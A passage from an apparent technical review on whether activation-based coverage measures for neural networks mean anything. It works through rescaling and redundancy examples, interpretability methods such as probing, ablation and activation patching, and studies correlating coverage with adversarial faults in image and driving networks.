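| C and D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |

One test with feature A and another with feature B activate all four neurons, so NC for the layer is 100% at any threshold below 1, even though the tests have exercised only two of the six features. If a tester also tried every other feature separately, the detector would be right each time. But when C and D occur together, it wrongly outputs 1 although A is absent. The same happens with every pair drawn from C, D, E and F, and these are six of the fifteen possible pairs.

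The activations for C and D are identical to those for A and B together, so no detector that reads only these four neurons can tell the two cases apart. If the test suite already includes A and B together, which the detector gets right, any coverage measure computed from this layer will count C and D as a repeat of that test. In a full network, an earlier layer might still distinguish the two inputs. A measure that included that layer could register the difference, but would not show that it mattered.

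Many researchers have concluded that neurons are the wrong units and turned to alternatives such as sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are more useful units than this conclusion suggests. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They looked for a small set of neurons that would preserve this preference when every other neuron was held at its average activation.

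About 200 neurons were enough, so neurons gave as compact a description as sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the layer's output, after the next set of weights had mixed the neurons' activations together. When Arora and colleagues used those outputs, they needed about a hundred times as many units.

Their result shows that a task may need only a few neurons, but it does not show that each neuron serves only one task. The neurons that help choose between "are" and "is" may also contribute to other behaviour, so a test that activates them might not involve a verb.

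### One behaviour, many activations

Networks with different activations can also behave the same way. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an activation of 0.6 on a test input. If we halve its incoming weights and bias and double its outgoing weights, its activation drops to 0.3, but the next layer receives the same numbers as before. For example, an outgoing weight of 2 becomes 4, so the neuron still contributes 1.2 (0.6 × 2 = 0.3 × 4).

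This works for every input because ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z) for any positive α, so the two networks behave identically. But the layer's activations are now (0.3, 1.0, 0), and NC at a threshold of 0.5 has fallen from 2/3 to 1/3.

An engineer can choose the coverage figure by rescaling each hidden neuron by a different factor. Small enough factors reduce NC for these neurons to zero. Large enough factors give the same NC as a threshold of zero, because any neuron that is active at all then exceeds the threshold.

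Rescaling can reverse a comparison between two test suites. Suppose suite P activates only neuron 1, at 0.6, and suite Q activates only neurons 2 and 3, at 0.4 each. With a threshold of 0.5, P covers one neuron and Q covers none. Doubling the activations of neurons 2 and 3 and halving their outgoing weights raises Q's coverage to two neurons and leaves P's at one.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, found the same weakness in a method for estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are. The method could give different uncertainties for networks that compute the same function. Pal and Rai point out that a quantity that changes under rescaling is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the network has learned. By that standard, NC with a positive threshold is a property of the weights. This is a problem for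 Ashmore and Banks's proposal to choose the better-covered of two networks that perform equally well, because the difference in coverage may be due only to scale.

Some coverage measures don't change when a neuron's activations are rescaled. k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage compare each neuron's activation with that neuron's range on the training data. Halving a neuron's activations also halves its range, so each test falls in the same section as before. Sign-sign coverage depends only on whether neurons are on or off, which rescaling doesn't change.

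These measures still change if the engineer adds neurons that the network doesn't use. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, but it counts towards coverage. In the layer of three neurons, adding an unused neuron whose activation never exceeds the threshold lowers NC from 2/3 to 2/4, and adding one whose activation always exceeds it raises NC to 3/4.

In the earlier k-multisection example, coverage was 7 of 20 sections (35%), including only one of neuron 3's five. Adding 96 unused copies of neuron 3 would lower coverage to 103 of 500 sections (20.6%).

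Sign-sign coverage is even more fragile, because it allows only one neuron in the earlier layer to change sign at a time. If each neuron in the layer has an unused copy, the copy changes sign whenever the original does, so no test suite can cover any pair that starts in that layer.

| Measure | Can change if a neuron is rescaled | Can change if unused neurons are added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold above 0 | yes | yes |
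| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | no | yes |
| k-multisection, boundary, strong activation | no | yes |
| Top-k neuron coverage | yes | yes |
| Sign-sign | no | yes |
| NLC | yes | yes |
| Distance-based surprise | yes | yes |

Rescaling by any positive factor leaves the output exactly the same for ReLU, but not for every activation function. For tanh, an S-shaped function that can be negative, reversing the signs of a neuron's constant and its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output the same but changes an activation of 0.8 to −0.8. Adding unused neurons leaves the output the same with any activation function.

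Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied weight changes that preserve the function of a network with a single hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of these changes affects activations only by adding neurons, duplicating them, scaling their activations, or undoing one of these steps. The more spare neurons a network has, the more its activations can vary while its function stays the same.

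They illustrated this with networks trained to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For each network, they recorded how similar its activations were for every pair of inputs. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. The similarity of two networks' activations therefore doesn't establish whether the networks behave similarly.

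In parts of a transformer, activations can change even more freely without changing the network's behaviour. Each block adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, without applying a function such as ReLU to each number. Elhage and colleagues explain that the individual numbers have no special status, because an engineer can mix them and adjust the following weights to undo the mixing. For example, rotating the pair (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). At a threshold of 0.5, this raises coverage from 50% to 100%, but the network's answers stay the same. Ren and colleagues count the outputs that blocks add to the residual stream among a language model's neurons, so part of the coverage they measure depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

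This freedom has limits. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that for some networks with a fixed layout, the only changes to the weights that preserve the function are rescaling and reordering neurons. Neither affects whether a given neuron is on or off, so in such a network the function determines the activation patterns, apart from the order of the neurons. A tester who compares suites on one finished network also doesn't have to worry about added neurons, but still has no reason to think that the scale training happened to give each neuron is right for a fixed threshold.

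Converting each network to a standard form before measuring coverage would remove some of the arbitrariness. Pal and Rai do this for their uncertainty estimates by fixing the balance between the sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. NC would then be the same for all rescaled versions of a network, but it would still depend on any unused neurons and on the balance, which Pal and Rai leave adjustable. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest possible weights leaves only one pattern of similarity for each function. Features then count in proportion to their contribution to the output, which is closer to what a coverage measure needs.

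### The same problem in ordinary code

Coverage of ordinary code also depends on how the programmer wrote it. Suppose a program must act when "(A or B) and C" is true. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of this expression takes four tests, and they must show that B alone can change the outcome. A programmer could instead store the result of "A or B" in a variable X and then check "X and C". Three tests now achieve full MC/DC:

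| A | B | C | X | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | false | false |

The last two tests show that B can change X, which is all that MC/DC requires for the first step. They don't show that B can change the final outcome. If the programmer had forgotten B and set X equal to A, all three tests would give the right outcome.

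The two correct versions of the program behave identically, but these three tests fully cover only one of them. An engineer can avoid the problem by replacing X with "A or B" before measuring coverage. The engineer can also tell from the names in the code what each condition is for, and so see that B needs its own test. A neuron's scale and its position in the layer don't indicate what the neuron is for.

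### One activation pattern, different outputs

An activation pattern is much more informative than NC, because it records which neurons are on together for a given input. In the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Huang compares a pattern to the path an ordinary program takes through its code, since the pattern fixes the result of every small "if" in the network. But two inputs with the same pattern can get different outputs.

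Once the pattern is fixed, so is the effect of each ReLU. The rest of the network consists of multiplications and additions, so the whole calculation reduces to a single linear formula:

output = w · x + c

Here x is the input, and w and c are constants that depend on the pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, called a linear region.

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and two classes tie along a decision boundary. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that each boundary is linear within a region, because the scores are. If a boundary passes through a region, inputs on opposite sides of it have the same activation pattern but get different answers.

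Suppose a network must decide whether a colour contains more red or more blue. It has two neurons, whose activations equal the amounts of red and blue. The score for "red" is the first activation. The score for "blue" should be the second activation, but training has left its weight at 0.5 instead of 1.

| Red | Blue | Score for "red" | Score for "blue" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | red |
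| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | blue |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | red (wrong) |

Both neurons are on for all three colours. The first two tests pass, and the third fails without adding a new activation pattern. The fault has moved the decision boundary to the wrong place within the region, much as the faulty altitude check switched at 9,000 instead of 2,500. To find the fault, the tester needs inputs near the correct boundary, and the activation pattern doesn't show where that is.

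Huang describes a measure called safety coverage, which counts a region as covered once a single test input falls inside it. Full safety coverage would therefore still miss the fault in this example. A program that checked the linear formula against the requirement for every input in the region would find the fault, and doing this for all regions would amount to formal verification.

The obstacle is the number of regions. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. Four neurons allow 16 patterns, 20 allow about a million, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Huang's example for a deep network is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

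Most of these patterns may be impossible to reach. A single layer of 100 neurons with two inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable on/off patterns, but it divides the input plane with at most 100 straight lines, which make no more than 5,051 regions, each with one pattern. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves a general upper limit that grows in proportion to k^(mn) for a network with m inputs and n hidden layers of k neurons each. This limit is still enormous for images, which have thousands of inputs. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that networks in practice have far fewer patterns than the theoretical maximum, but the number can still be far too large to test one by one.

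In a large image classifier, the more practical difficulty is that two photographs hardly ever share a pattern, so counting patterns amounts to counting inputs. Ma and colleagues met this problem with top-k patterns. Measures such as neuron coverage (NC) avoid it by discarding most of the pattern, but they group many inputs that the network treats differently.

Activations still carry information about the output. *NCCR* (2025) reports that images with the same label activate very similar sets of neurons, which differ distinctly from those that images with other labels activate. So a suite's NC depends partly on which classes of image it contains. *NCCR* argues against trying to raise NC for its own sake, since the inputs of each class should activate a fairly fixed set of neurons.

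## Does an active neuron affect the output?

A neuron can be active on an input, and even carry information about it, without influencing the network's output. The unused neurons of the previous section, whose outgoing weights are all zero, are the simplest case. A neuron's activity, the information that can be read from it and its effect on the output therefore each need separate evidence. Neuron coverage (NC) records only activity. Causality-aware coverage also tests whether neurons depend on each other, but not whether the output depends on them. Researchers use probes to look for information that can be read from neurons, and ablation and activation patching to test whether the output depends on them.

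### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model represents the gender of a sentence's subject. The researcher runs the model on 2,000 sentences labelled "masculine" or "feminine" and records the layer's activations. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations on half of the sentences, without changing the model, and measures the probe's accuracy on the other half. If the probe does much better than chance, the layer carries information about gender.

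As Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, finding information in a layer doesn't necessarily explain how the model uses it, and the model may not use it at all. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a copy of a language model that is identical except for one extra neuron. The neuron outputs −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one but has no outgoing weights. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, although nothing later in the network uses it.

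A probe's success means even less if the probe is very flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, ignoring rounding, an untrained transformer almost surely gives different inputs different activations. In principle, a flexible enough probe could therefore read any property of a text from a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have tried to correct for this, for example by checking how much a probe can memorise, but have not agreed on how complex a probe may be.

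### Switching neurons off

To ablate a neuron, a researcher sets its activation to a fixed value, often zero, and runs the rest of the network as usual. The resulting drop in accuracy, or rise in another measure of error, shows how much the network relied on the neuron.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether neurons that respond mainly to one class of image matter most. They measured each neuron's class selectivity:

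selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on all other classes has a selectivity of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had a correlation of 0.095 with the damage that ablation caused, and removing many of the highly selective neurons made little difference. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the units were feature maps, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of the image. The correlation there was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. So even when a neuron's activations correspond to a recognisable kind of input, testers learn little about its importance by covering it.

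A later study, described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), found the same for single neurons, but when it removed several neurons together, it found signs that selectivity helps a little. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks with a penalty on selectivity instead of removing neurons. The networks didn't need selective neurons to perform well, and some did worse if they learned them.

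*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters early in training. It also cites a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, in which increasing selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial examples and reducing it made them more robust to naturalistic changes in the images. The 2018 finding still holds for single neurons in trained image classifiers, but it doesn't show that selectivity has no function.

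### Backups

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that ablation studies may conflict because neurons can be redundant. Suppose a network outputs 1 if the activations of two neurons, h₁ and h₂, add up to at least 1. If both activations are 1 on some input, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1.

| Neurons removed | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 |
| neuron 1 | 1 | 1 |
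| neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

If the output changes only when two neurons are removed together, a researcher who removes one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every subset would avoid this mistake, but even 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets.

Each neuron in this example does the same thing whether or not the other is there. In language models, removing one part can also change what the remaining parts contribute, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. They calculated each head's direct effect, the amount its output adds directly to the score of the correct next word. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the score by 0.5. If the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the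 model has made up the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B, a small language model, on a million tokens (words or parts of words), replacing one attention head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, later parts of the model compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The same happened in other model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

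Normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, may have accounted for 30% of the repair. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. Removing the head would lower the score to 14.5, but if normalisation enlarges everything by 2%, the score becomes 14.79. It then drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

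Other repair comes from particular components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that it must complete with the correct one of two names. When three heads that normally supply the name were removed, two later heads that normally work against copying accounted for 39% of the repair. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

### Swapping activations

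Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain the procedure with landmarks in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the stored activation in that component's place.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", or how far the scores of the two words move.

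If the answer changes, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Researchers can patch in either direction, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They can take an activation from a corrupted input, which lacks the relevant information, and put it into a normal run to see whether the component is necessary. Or they can put a normal activation into a corrupted run to see whether the component is sufficient.

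The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same neuron. In the redundancy example, suppose the corrupted input sets both neurons to 0, so the output is 0. Setting just one neuron to 0 in the normal run leaves the output at 1, so neither neuron is necessary. But setting just one neuron to 1 in the corrupted run raises the output to 1, so each neuron is sufficient.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a neuron at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the reverse in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model had to choose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no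 effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages, or with their activations on other capital questions, also had almost no effect.

This is because these neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, typically varying by about 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The answer depended on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried anything specific to Paris. After one such question, the others would add almost nothing to NC for these neurons, however well or badly the model answered them. The experiment used only ten questions, though a second set of ten showed the same pattern.

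### When patching creates the effect

An intervention can also give a network activations that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods often do this. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what the later layers compute, but misleading if the artificial activations activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

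Makelov and colleagues showed how such a route can appear when researchers patch a direction across several neurons. A small invented network illustrates the problem. Its input x is 0 or 1, its three neurons have activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, x, 0), and its output is h₁ + 2h₃. Neuron 1 carries x to the output. Neuron 2 also carries x but has no outgoing weight. Neuron 3 could change the output, but it is always off.

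A researcher now runs the network with x = 0 and patches in activations from a run with x = 1:

| What the researcher patches | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| neuron 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| neurons 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| only the direction in which neurons 2 and 3 rise equally | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 1 in neuron 2, and patching along the shared direction splits this difference between neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 3 turns on, and the output becomes 1, as if x were 1. The researcher might conclude that this direction carries x to the output, even though the network uses neuron 1 for this.

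Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model performing the task with two names, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which direction to patch. DAS also found a direction elsewhere that represented the same information faithfully, so they don't reject the method, but they want more evidence than a successful patch.

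Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. According to *Parasite Features*, they argued that a direction can represent a real feature even if later layers ignore part of it, so relying on the ignored part doesn't make an explanation false. They also pointed out that DAS still lets researchers predict and control the model, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). Both points are reasonable, but control is not enough for a tester, who needs to know what happens on real inputs. In the invented network, the patch controls the output perfectly through a neuron that no real input turns on.

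*Parasite Features* reports a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B, which can add two-digit numbers. Sutter and colleagues looked for the "carry", the 1 that goes to the tens column when the last digits add up to more than 9. If a researcher finds the carry, patching its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

They found a pair of directions that allowed this kind of control. But removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. They concluded that the search had linked two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that shifts the answer by ten. They acknowledge that self-repair, where other parts of the model compensate for the removal, could also have kept the drop small.

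The size of an effect can also mislead. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. Similarly, in the invented network, patching the direction across neurons 2 and 3 had an effect that patching both neurons together did not. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, patching one learned direction moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire review.

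Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains a direction in a network's activations to change the output as much as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input. This removed most of the excess effect, so much of the direction's apparent strength had come from the search. They judge learned directions against patching the whole state because it involves no training.

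### Can several explanations fit the same network?

Even a complete search of a tiny network can leave many possible explanations of how it works. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. A programmer could write this as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". They asked whether the usual tests would identify a single such algorithm in the network.

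Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, as if it were a network by itself. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to patching as the algorithms' intermediate steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

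To apply modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to a network, testers would have to take the conditions from an explanation of the network instead of from source code. If several algorithms fit the network equally well, each can supply different conditions and call for different tests.

The number of circuits depends partly on a lenient standard, under which any circuit counts if it gives the right outputs when run alone. Suppose the two neurons in the redundancy example always turn on and off together. Neuron 1 alone, neuron 2 alone and the pair would then count as three perfect circuits, although the network uses both neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must justify what it leaves out. But redundancy doesn't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of readings.

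It is hard to predict from these experiments what would happen in a large model. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, while training the network on more tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number. Language models are much larger and trained on far more varied tasks, which could push the number in opposite directions.

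*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reaches a more extreme result about alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm and back. A researcher can patch a variable in the translated version and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm fits every network that meets five conditions:

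- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer can lead to every possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The last condition is less restrictive than it sounds. In practice, flexible maps matched an algorithm for the two-name task with 100% accuracy on test examples, even in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A flexible enough map can apparently supply the computation that the network lacks.

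However, the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. It also doesn't apply to linear maps, which most researchers use. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model had been trained to do the task. Linear maps reduce the problem, but the carry experiment shows that they can still find false features.

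Studies of language models published in 2026 reach different conclusions about how much the choice between explanations matters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and attributes this to superposition. Yavuz found examples using two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching 12 neurons with activations from the first step made three small models prefer the intermediate answer ("France") in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping groups that could each produce this effect alone.

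Makou and colleagues argue that differences between circuits can be superficial. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also tested their method on small transformers trained to follow two different rules, and it detected the difference. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it obtained from different but defensible choices of analysis were not interchangeable.

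Swapping the examples for equivalent ones can also change the circuit a search finds, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that the circuit will stay stable. Such a guarantee would apply to only one trained network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that all tracked perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The smallest group that carried this information in at least 90% of patching tests had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An engineer who retrains a network would therefore have to check any explanation again, even if the new network's test results are identical.

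## Does higher activation coverage find more faults?

In most studies of image and driving networks, test suites with higher activation coverage did not reliably expose more faults. Some coverage measures did well on particular networks, but often only for one kind of attack or one choice of settings. Most of the main studies, which date from 2019 to 2023, count an adversarial example that fools the network as a fault, and this explains much of the disagreement between them.

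### Larger suites or better ones?

The papers that proposed the early measures supported them by showing that coverage rises when adversarial examples are added to a test suite. The researchers typically made an adversarial version of each image in an ordinary set, then compared the coverage of the ordinary images with that of both sets together. The combined set had higher coverage, but it was also twice as large.

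*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020; not the group that studied real faults in Java projects) added a control that the early experiments lacked, comparing adversarial examples with the same number of ordinary images. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 5,000 test images reached a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.50%. The early experiments therefore couldn't show that coverage responds to faults, because adding ordinary images would also have increased it.

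Test-generation tools such as DeepXplore have a similar problem, because they also search directly for inputs on which networks disagree. In a preliminary study, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, whereas ordinary images were very sparse in it. If adversarial examples are everywhere, searching a new part of the space does little to help a tester find them. The researchers conclude that earlier tools probably found faults because they searched for wrong outputs, rather than because they reached high coverage.

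### Suites of equal size

To separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size, Chen and colleagues built 500 suites each of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs for each attack, using nine combinations of network and data. Each suite randomly mixed ordinary inputs with altered ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the proportion of altered inputs, which is 1 if suites with more altered inputs always have higher coverage. Not every alteration fooled the network, but counting the network's wrong answers instead gave much the same results.

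The table gives some of the correlations for suites of 1,000. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, is an attack that looks for a small change to an input that makes the network's output wrong. Dave and Chauffeur are networks that predict steering angles from photographs of the road. Surprise here means the version of surprise coverage that uses the density of the training activations.

| Network and data | Alteration | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise |
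|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | C&W | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | C&W | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | C&W | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | C&W | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | C&W | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | C&W | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Dave, driving | covered patches | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
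| Dave, driving | changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| Chauffeur, driving | covered patches | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Chauffeur, driving | changed lighting | −0.06 | −0.99 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Across 29 combinations of network and attack, k-multisection coverage had a positive correlation of at least 0.4 in only one, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best of the five structural measures tested, but its correlation reached 0.4 in only five combinations.

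Changing the kind of alteration could reverse the result. On Dave, strong activation coverage rose with the proportion of images that had covered patches but fell with the proportion that had changed lighting. A tester who didn't know which alteration a suite contained could not tell whether high coverage was a good or bad sign.

The correlation also depended on the strength of the attack. On ResNet-20, the correlation for strong activation coverage was 0.72 with FGSM, an attack that takes a single step of fixed size, but only 0.14 with C&W. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM doesn't try to keep the change small, so its images lie further from ordinary ones and more easily push activations outside their training range. Strong activation coverage may therefore partly measure how much an attack alters the images.

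Sign-sign coverage, the measure inspired by modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), was too slow to compute for the main study. In a smaller experiment with 200 suites for VGG-16, its correlation with the proportion of adversarial examples was −0.54. The experiment tested only one network and one attack, but its result does not support the idea that a closer analogy with MC/DC solves the problem.

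Surprise coverage did much better, with at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine combinations of network and data. However, it hardly worked on ImageNet, and it depended heavily on its upper limit. Chen and colleagues first set this limit at the highest surprise value among all the test inputs. When they lowered it to leave out the most surprising tenth, the correlation for C&W fell from 0.91 to −0.21 on LeNet-5 and from 0.68 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. Presumably many adversarial examples then exceeded the limit, so suites that contained more of them had fewer inputs left to fill the buckets. Testers use the limit to exclude irrelevant images but have no guidance on where to set it.

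Chen and colleagues suggest combining surprise with activations above the training range, the part of structural coverage that looked most useful. They didn't test the combination, so their study doesn't show that the two kinds of measure complement each other.

Chen and colleagues also built suites from ordinary inputs alone, which is closer to what most testers have. In 45 of 61 cases, coverage had no significant correlation with the proportion of wrong answers, and it never had a moderate positive correlation. Even for surprise coverage, the correlation fell to between −0.21 and 0.12. They attribute this to the small number of errors on ordinary inputs, but that explanation doesn't seem to fit VGG-19, which gets about 35% of its ImageNet pictures wrong.

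A more general reason is that random suites from one pool are too alike. If a network is wrong on 35% of a pool, the error rates of random suites of 1,000 inputs typically vary by only about 1.5 percentage points, so even a good measure would have little variation to predict. The result is therefore weak evidence against coverage on ordinary inputs, but it means that the high correlations for surprise come entirely from suites with altered inputs.

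### Raising coverage on purpose

Another approach is to force coverage up and see whether attacks succeed more often. Harel-Canada and colleagues did this by modifying two standard attacks. An ordinary attack looks for a small change to an image that makes the network's answer wrong. They added a third aim, which was to spread the activations in a layer more evenly. For C&W, the program minimised

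(size of the change) + c × (a score that falls as the answer becomes wrong) + λ × (unevenness of the activations)

Here c and λ set the importance of each aim. Spreading the activations can turn on inactive neurons and so raise neuron coverage (NC). At a threshold of 0.2, the method raised NC by an average of 17% of its original value. But at a threshold of 0.75, it lowered NC by an average of 16% in one steering network, perhaps because it pulled some strongly active neurons below the threshold.

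Harel-Canada and colleagues produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each for six image classifiers and two steering networks. They counted a fault whenever the network got an altered image wrong. For steering, they divided the possible angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counted an answer as wrong if it fell in a different interval from the correct angle. An error of 0.2 degrees that crossed a boundary would therefore count as a fault, while an error of 1.8 degrees within one interval would not.

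They calculated 64 correlations between NC and attack success, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Of these, 23 were positive, 33 were negative and eight had no value. Only two of the positive correlations were strong (at least 0.7), and only one of the negative ones was. NC had no consistent relationship with attack success. On one network, for example, the correlation was −0.67 with a threshold of 0 and 0.76 with a threshold of 0.2.

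Part of any negative relationship may come from the method. The average success rate was 65% with λ at 0, 53% with λ at 1 and 35% with λ at 100,000. Giving more weight to a third aim leaves less room to optimise for the other two, whatever the third aim is. To find out whether coverage itself does harm, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with an equally demanding aim unrelated to coverage.

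Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether the altered images looked natural, using two scores. The first measures how confidently a separate image classifier recognises each image and how many classes the images cover. The second compares the statistics of the altered images with those of the originals. Of 64 correlations between NC and naturalness, one was strongly positive, while in 44 higher NC went with less natural images. If a network fails on an image that no camera would take, the failure may not reveal a fault that needs fixing.

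The third check was output balance, which measures how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes. Balance is highest when every class receives the same number of answers and zero when the network gives every image the same answer. Of the 64 correlations between output balance and NC, three were strongly positive and 21 were negative. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher NC tends to push images towards those classes. The resulting suite can have higher coverage but test a narrower range of answers.

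Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making NC the goal of test generation, and their evidence supports that warning. They don't make the broader claim that NC is useless.

### Does coverage lead to better networks?

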